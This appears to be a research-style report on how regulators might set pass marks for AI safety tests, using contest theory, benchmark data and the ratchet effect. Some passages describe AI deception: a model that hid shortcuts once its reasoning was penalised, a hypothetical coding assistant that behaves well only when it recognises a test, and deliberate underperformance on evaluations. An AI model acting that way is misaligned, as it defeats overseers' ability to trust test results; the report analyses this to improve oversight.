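With fixed noise, the choice between winner-take-all and equal sharing depends on the shape of the noise. But when players choose their own noise, Kim and colleagues find that winner-take-all produces at least as much average effort as any other scheme. This holds whether the cost of effort rises at an increasing rate, at a decreasing rate, or switches once from one to the other. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) claimed the result for costs of any shape in a draft two years earlier, but the later version leaves the general case as a conjecture.

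For costs like those in the running example, which rise ever faster, winner-take-all only ties. Every division of the prizes that leaves the last place with nothing draws the same effort, given by

e·c′(e) = V/n

where V is now the total prize and n the number of players. With a prize of 100, two developers each do 11.2 points of work and six each do 6.5. A larger top prize changes only the spread of results. With two developers and a single prize, scores spread evenly between 60 and about 82. With six, half of all models score within about 1.2 points of 60, while a lucky one can score almost 99.

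The prize schemes are no longer tied if the level of risk affects how many resources a contestant needs. If bold methods take more resources, winner-take-all becomes the worst scheme for effort, and equal prizes for everyone but the last become the best. Winner-take-all is strictly best if consistency takes more resources. That seems more likely in AI safety, where developers have to find and fix rare failures, but this is a guess.

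Kim and colleagues add that an organiser who dislikes variable results, as a safety regulator usually does, may prefer to share the prize, whatever the shape of costs. A premium for the safest model therefore looks less attractive than it did with fixed noise, since it may encourage developers to gamble without making them work harder. Heavy-tailed noise also becomes a weaker reason to share prizes, because developers could change the tails in response. When the organiser doesn't know how the noise is distributed, Drugov and Ryvkin's robust prize scheme is highly unequal in small tournaments, which favours a large top prize if there are only a few developers.

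### Scores that improved when behaviour did not

In the best-known case of cheating on a safety-related test, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched temporarily to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists this with several other examples, including smartphones that run faster during common benchmarks. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but a software update timed to take effect months later made the printers reject them.

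The gaming of fuel-consumption ratings better illustrates the ordinary pressure a pass mark creates, because much of it was legal. The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found that this gaming increased sharply in Europe after governments tightened their policies. They also estimated that car buyers gained on balance, because gaming made compliance cheaper and so kept prices down. That gain would do little to reassure a safety regulator, whose main concern is harm to people who may never have bought the product.

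Scores can also stop tracking behaviour without anyone intending it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run for one of its models in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A training penalty acts on a model far more directly than a pass mark acts on a company, so we can infer little about pass marks from the size of this effect.

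A model that can recognise a test creates a harder problem. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that thinks there is an even chance that its coding assistant would deliberately write insecure code, so it runs 1,000 tests. If a bad model misbehaves 1 percent of the time, both in tests and in real use, a clean record cuts the chance that the model is bad to less than 1 in 20,000. But a bad model that could tell tests from real use would behave well in all 1,000 tests, so a clean record would leave the chance at even. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help, because the model would already have a perfect score.

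### Hidden test items

The usual response to test preparation is to keep the questions secret, as AILuminate does. Secrecy makes preparation less productive, but how much this helps depends on how developers' costs work. If safety work and preparation share one pool of resources, cutting the yield of preparation from 1.1 points per unit to 0.9 shifts all effort back to safety work. If they have separate costs and preparation becomes four times as expensive, the developer does 2.5 points of it at the best mark instead of 10. Safety work stays at 10 points, so the regulator mainly gains a more accurate score.

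Dave and colleagues tested the effect of keeping benchmark questions private in their simulation, which has six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. They measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark matched most closely. Switching all the benchmarks from public to private narrowed the gap on 10 and widened it on three. It widened because the hidden questions rewarded a different mix of skills. On a benchmark of clinical reasoning, for example, the hidden questions put less weight on medical knowledge and more on general reasoning, at which the simulated developers were already strong.

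The result that matters more for pass marks is that, in the runs where developers followed fixed rules, at least 93 percent of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently. The effect on the abilities was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. So in this simulation secrecy changed the scores but hardly changed what developers built. Dave and colleagues chose the strength of this scoring effect themselves, and they say it is unclear whether the mechanism would apply where a regulator controls access to the market. The simulation should be treated only as a source of hypotheses, which is how they present it.

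Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. To address this, testers have to make the test look like ordinary use, or at least check whether the model has noticed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

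### Limits on attempts

Nobody appears to have measured how a limit on attempts affects AI developers' safety work, so the case for one rests on how retries change the odds of passing. Under a limit on official attempts, a developer can still train five models, test them privately and submit the best. This makes the submitted model safer if the models really differ in safety, but if they differ only in luck, the one with the best private score is no more likely than the others to pass the official test. The limit therefore removes the benefit of selecting a lucky result and keeps most of the benefit of selecting a safer model, provided that the private and official tests don't share the same flaws.

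A strict limit on attempts has a drawback, because a developer that fails should be able to fix its model and try again. The regulator could require a documented change before each new attempt and use fresh questions for the new test. If it doesn't require a change, it could average all the results for the same version of a model. With fewer attempts, developers would also learn about the hidden questions more slowly.

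### Audits after release

An audit after release can measure how a model behaves in real use, which the pass mark is supposed to predict. Even a small expected penalty for a discrepancy between the two could be enough to move a developer from test preparation to safety work. The developer with one pool of resources, for which preparation yields 1.1 points per unit of work, would switch if each point of preparation carried an expected penalty of about 0.4. If half of the models pass and inspectors audit one in ten of those, a model has a 5% chance of being audited, so the actual penalty would have to be about 8 per inflated point. A developer that inflated its score by 12 points would owe nearly 100 if an audit caught it, about the full value of the release.

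This calculation assumes that auditors can tell how much of a score came from preparation. An audit that repeats the original test would not reveal this. Timing also matters, since an inspection of the HP printers in the first months after the update would have found nothing wrong. Dave and colleagues suggest using their simulation to study how well audits enforce voluntary safety commitments when developers are penalized for breaking them, but they have not yet run that experiment.

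## Unequal developers, few scores and a moving peak

To set the pass mark at a typical score, a regulator has to find out what that score is. This would be fairly simple if developers were identical, as the theorem of Drugov and colleagues assumes, because the peak in everyone's scores would also be each developer's most likely score. But real developers differ in how thoroughly they plan to manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve of them on this at between 8 and 34 percent, with a median of 18. The ratings concern documents rather than the behaviour of models, but firms whose ratings differ fourfold probably don't all start from the same level of safety.

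### One mark for two kinds of developer

Suppose half of all developers would score 40 on average without safety work and the other half would score 80, with everything else as in the running example. The table shows what one developer of each kind does under different pass marks.

| Pass mark | Effort of a developer starting at 40 | Effort of a developer starting at 80 | Total effort | Share of all models that pass |
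|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 75% |
| 60 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3 | 51% |
| 70 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4 | 46% |
| 90 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 25% |

A mark of 60, the average starting score, is close to the worst choice. It is out of reach for the weaker developers and too easy for the stronger ones, so extra work rarely changes whether either group passes. A mark of 50 or 90 produces about three times as much effort, nearly all of it from one group.

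The theorem's version with several peaks doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that players land near one peak or another by luck. If these developers learned which group they belonged to only after doing the work, a mark of 45 or 85 would draw 5 points from each. But a developer with weak safety methods usually knows this before starting the work.

The loss is smaller when the groups are closer together. With starting scores of 50 and 70, the pooled scores form one broad peak at 60, so the regulator could easily miss that there are two groups. A single mark of about 62 would still bring about 14 of the 20 points of improvement that the two developers could make.

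A regulator may also care which developers do the work. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, note that a research competition gains most from the efforts of its ablest entrants, while a firm whose staff handle sensitive data may gain more by motivating the weakest. They study contests without a pass mark, among three or more players, where stronger players tend to perform better at any given effort. When only the winner gets a prize, stronger players work harder. When everyone except the last gets the same prize, weaker players work harder because they are in more danger of coming last. With several equal prizes, players of middling strength may work hardest.

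A deployment gate can shift effort in the same way. If weaker developers' models pose most of the danger, a mark of 50 leads those developers to improve their models, but half of the models still pass. A mark of 90 keeps out nearly all of these models but gives their developers no reason to improve them.

Contest theory gives no general answer on whether excluding weak contestants increases effort. In an all-pay auction, excluding a strong bidder can raise total effort, because the others no longer expect to lose. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, studies contests where effort improves a contestant's odds of a good result over a bad one, as when a firm searches for a competent subcontractor. In that model, it may be better to exclude a weak contestant instead, and greater inequality can sometimes encourage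 effort.

### Separate marks for separate groups

If the pass mark were 50 for the weaker developers and 90 for the stronger ones, every developer would do 10 points of work. In the simulation of North Carolina's schools, pass marks based on each pupil's own earlier score also raised average effort, though by at most 10 percent.

Separate marks are hard to defend on a safety test. A weaker developer's approved models would score about 58 on average, while a stronger developer's withheld models would score about 82. The public would get the more dangerous model, and the stronger developer could fairly complain that the regulator was punishing it for its past work. Developers would also try to get into the weaker group, for instance by releasing models through a new subsidiary.

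Drugov and colleagues remark that equal treatment is attractive when players start out alike, and that their results don't apply if the organiser treats active players differently. Other contest models do allow biased rules, under which the best performer need not win. Such a rule may be acceptable for a sales bonus, but it defeats the purpose of a safety gate if it approves the less safe of two models.

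A fairer alternative is to set the same two pass marks for every developer. If a score of 45 earned a limited release worth 50 and a score of 85 earned a full release worth another 50, each developer would do about 5 points of work. The total would be 10 points, the same as under the best single mark, but both groups would contribute. The lower mark would still have to be high enough for a limited release to be acceptably safe.

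### A check on whether the mark is right

Drugov and colleagues end their paper with a way to test an existing standard against data. With enough results, the organiser can estimate the distribution of performance and find its peak. If there is only one peak, the organiser should raise a standard that is below it and lower one that is above it. With information on costs as well, the organiser can estimate the best standard directly.

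A simpler check uses only the pass rate. At the best standard, it should be one half if the noise is symmetric and higher if the noise is positively skewed (with a long upper tail). If similar tournaments with different numbers of players have different pass rates, at least some of their standards are probably wrong.

Both checks rely on the players being identical. In the example with starting scores of 40 and 80, a mark of 60 passes 51 percent of models, which looks almost perfect, but that mark draws less than a third of the effort that the best single mark would.

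### How actual safety scores are spread

On its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons graded four of 15 English-language systems Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Requiring Good would pass 12 systems and requiring Very Good would pass four. Neither number is close to half the systems, and five grades are too broad to locate a peak more exactly. The list also mixes different kinds of product. For example, one Mistral model earned Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output.

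Voluntary testing can leave gaps too. In a separate set of results, MLCommons graded only three systems and left out three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, because the providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. A regulator that used such a list would be estimating the typical score of only the developers who agreed to appear on it.

The same models can score close together on one test and far apart on another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected scores from two sets of tests run by Stanford University in November 2025. The first column comes from the Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and the second from its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Both are shown here on a 100-point scale.

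| Developer and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 98 | 93 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 90 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 74 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 91 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 87 | 48 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | 84 | 40 |

The standard deviation of models' scores is about 5 points on HELM Safety and 22 on AIR-Bench. HELM Safety averages five tests, and every model scored at least 92 on four of them. Scores vary widely only on the fifth, HarmBench, where they range from 40 to 98.

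The models fall into three pairs by their AIR-Bench scores. A pass mark at the average score of 69 would be close to the scores of Google DeepMind and Meta, far below those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and far above those of DeepSeek and xAI. If these differences reflect what each company can expect to score before it starts work, that mark would mainly motivate Google DeepMind and Meta.

A newer version of the test shows a clearer peak, but the peak's meaning is doubtful. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models, and nine scored between 48 and 64. Developers had long since replaced several of those nine, such as GPT-4o. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 100 because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A pass mark of about 58 would suit the nine but require no improvement from a developer with such a filter.

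Other recent results vary as much in shape:

- EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives preliminary scores for 17 models. The top fifteen score between 66 and 81, and eight of them are between 70 and 73, so there seems to be one narrow peak.
- *DeepSight* (2026), which tests for severe risks, describes 14 models as falling into tiers, with about 13 points between the best and worst overall scores.
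- *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found overall scores from 52 to 86. Across all models and types of harm, the median was 82 and the mean only 73, which points to a long tail of bad results.

With such a tail, a mark at the peak would usually fail more than half of the models. Drugov and colleagues mention only symmetric and positively skewed noise in their check, so a regulator that expected at least half of the models to pass might set the mark too low.

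Scores that pile up near 100 create a different problem. Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. They studied 60 benchmarks, covering much more than safety, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of them had high or very high saturation. On a saturated test, the peak is close to the ceiling, and a few unlucky answers decide who passes. The regulator would learn more from a harder test than from moving the mark. Harder questions also move the peak. When Naphade and colleagues replaced the 2024 prompts, scores fell by 6 points on average, but by 20 for one of DeepSeek's models and not at all for some others.

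### Where the noise comes from

Rerunning the same test changes the total very little. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, under different random seeds and settings. Between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, got different verdicts on different runs. For one model, a single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5 percent of the time. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the total, so if prompts vary independently, this 7.5 percent disagreement rate implies a standard deviation of less than 1 point in the model's refusal rate.

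The choice of test matters far more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on every combination of the questions and scoring methods from five benchmarks. For a typical model, the unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across scoring methods and 9.9 points across sets of questions. In an extreme case, one scoring method classified 97 percent of the responses to a set of questions as unsafe, while another classified 12 percent of the same responses that way. On a scale where higher is safer, the typical score would be 3 or 88, depending on the scoring method.

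Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that the ranking is least stable in the middle. The safest and least safe models kept nearly the same places under every combination, but one middle-ranked model moved across nine of the 13 places. This is partly because scores in the middle are close together, so small changes reorder them. A pass mark at the typical score would fall among these models, so it would give less consistent results than a mark near either end.

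A developer can also be strong on one test and weak on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the tests and the safest on a third. A regulator that sorted developers into groups would therefore have to do so separately for each test.

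In the theorem, noise means only what a developer can't predict when it decides how much work to do. A scoring method the regulator has announced is not noise, and neither is a lasting difference between developers. In the example with starting scores of 40 and 80, pooled scores have a standard deviation of about 22, but the noise each developer faces has a standard deviation of only 10. A regulator that mistook the whole spread for noise would greatly underestimate the damage a badly placed mark does.

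### What six developers can show

A regulator interested in the most advanced models has about six developers to learn from. Fairly large collections of scores exist; *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses results for 77 to 82 models on four benchmarks. But such collections pool old and new models from many kinds of developer, and several models from one company are not independent evidence.

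Suppose all six developers are identical and their typical score after responding to the gate is 70. The average of their six scores would usually be within about 4 points of 70, but about one time in twenty it would be off by more than 8. A mark of 62 would still draw 8.2 points of effort, while a mark of 78 would draw only 3.5. If the goal is effort, a regulator with few scores should therefore set the mark slightly below its estimate.

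The pass rate is even less informative. If four of the six pass, the regulator can hardly tell whether the mark is right, because this happens 23 percent of the time at a mark of 70 and 27 percent of the time at a mark of 60. The regulator would need about two dozen independent results to have an 80 percent chance of telling these two marks apart.

The regulator also can't learn the shape of a distribution from six scores. It would see two groups if they were 40 points apart, but not if they were 20 points apart, and it can't tell whether the noise is skewed. It has to assume a shape, perhaps based on many training runs from one cooperative developer.

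Real data are probably worse than this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks. The reliability of a combined score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score might be nearly useless or very good. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not decide whether a developer may deploy a model. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and flattery, so a test for a single, well-defined danger could still be more reliable.

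A regulator can reasonably get at most a rough range from six developers. It can tell that a mark is 20 points too high or that everyone passes easily, but it can't find the peak to within a few points.

### Following the average

A regulator that starts with a poor estimate can correct it over time. Suppose it first sets the mark at 60, the average score before the gate existed, and then resets it each round to the previous round's average. Suppose also that developers respond to each mark without thinking about the next one.

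| Round | Pass mark | Effort, in points | Average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 67.5 | 9.7 | 69.7 | 59% |
| 3 | 69.7 | 9.97 | 70.0 | 51% |

By the third round, effort is almost at its maximum, and the regulator has not needed to know what safety work costs or what a release is worth. The method also corrects a first mark that is too high. A mark of 80 draws only 2 points of effort, so the average falls to 62, and a mark of 62 then draws 8.2.

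Resetting the pass mark to the average score each round doesn't work when developers are unequal. If one group starts at 40 and the other at 80, the mark moves from 60 to about 61 and stays there, because the average remains in the gap between the two groups. Total effort is less than 3 points.

The table also assumes that every new model starts from 60. If safety methods improve and each new generation starts 5 points higher than the last, the previous average is always 5 points out of date. Effort then settles at 8.8 points, and 69 percent of models pass. That is a modest loss, and the regulator could reduce it by adding the expected improvement to each mark.

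### Developers who see the next mark coming

If good scores lead to stricter pass marks, developers may hold back to keep the next mark low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is a factory manager under central planning who avoids beating the plan by too much. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed the problem in 1985 for a planner who doesn't know how productive the enterprise is.

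In the running example, suppose each developer's mark is its own last average score, and each cares as much about the next round as about this one. At the peak, an extra point of effort is worth 4 now, but it also raises the developer's next mark by a point, which takes away 4 in the next round. The gain and loss cancel out, so the developer does no safety work.

If the mark is instead the average of all developers' scores, each developer has less influence on it. With two developers, an extra point from one raises the next mark by half a point, and effort is 5 points. With six developers, effort is 8.3 points. Individual marks are therefore the most exposed to the ratchet effect, even though they looked like a solution for unequal developers.

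The pass rate doesn't reveal this either. A developer that does no work and faces a mark of 60 passes half the time, and its average score equals the mark, which satisfies both of Drugov and colleagues' checks.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which ratchet effects were substantial when firms and workers had no alternative partners. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them, whether it favoured firms or workers. A company facing a single national regulator is closer to the first case, but one that can easily move to another country is closer to the second.

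Senior managers seem to fare better than the theory predicts. *The Ratchet Effect*, a 2024 study based on nine annual surveys, found strong evidence that companies raised targets after good performance. But managers who had done well found their next targets easier. This suggests that the companies raised targets by less than performance had improved, which would let managers keep some of the benefit of their hard work. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

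Adjusting the mark more slowly helps only to the extent that developers care less about distant rounds. If the regulator moves the mark only a quarter of the way toward the latest average each time, an extra point of effort raises the next mark by a quarter as much as it would under full adjustment, but the increase fades slowly over many rounds, so the total penalty is the same.

Another remedy is to base each developer's pass mark on the other developers' scores. With six identical developers, each would face the average of the other five, and none could lower its own pass mark by holding back. AILuminate already partly does this, because a company that publishes no small open-weight model can't affect the reference system behind the relative grades. Developers could still agree to hold back. In the example, all six would gain, because each would still have an even chance of passing without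 spending 20 on safety work.

Announcing marks in advance removes the motive altogether, as long as developers believe the announcement. If the regulator fixes the mark at 70 for the next five years, a high score won't change the mark during that time. Japan's Top Runner programme gives manufacturers several years' notice of each target, although later targets still depend on the best products of the day. The regulator has to forecast progress, and underestimating it does less damage than overestimating it. A mark set 10 points below the best pass mark still draws 7.5 points of effort, while one set 10 points above it draws only 2.

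The promise is hard to keep. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that when a contract leaves one side some discretion, that side can use whatever the other has revealed. If every model passes easily in the second year of a five-year schedule, the regulator will be under pressure to raise the pass mark, especially after an accident. The promise would be more believable if a law fixed the schedule and listed the grounds for an early change, which could include evidence of a new danger but not high scores alone.
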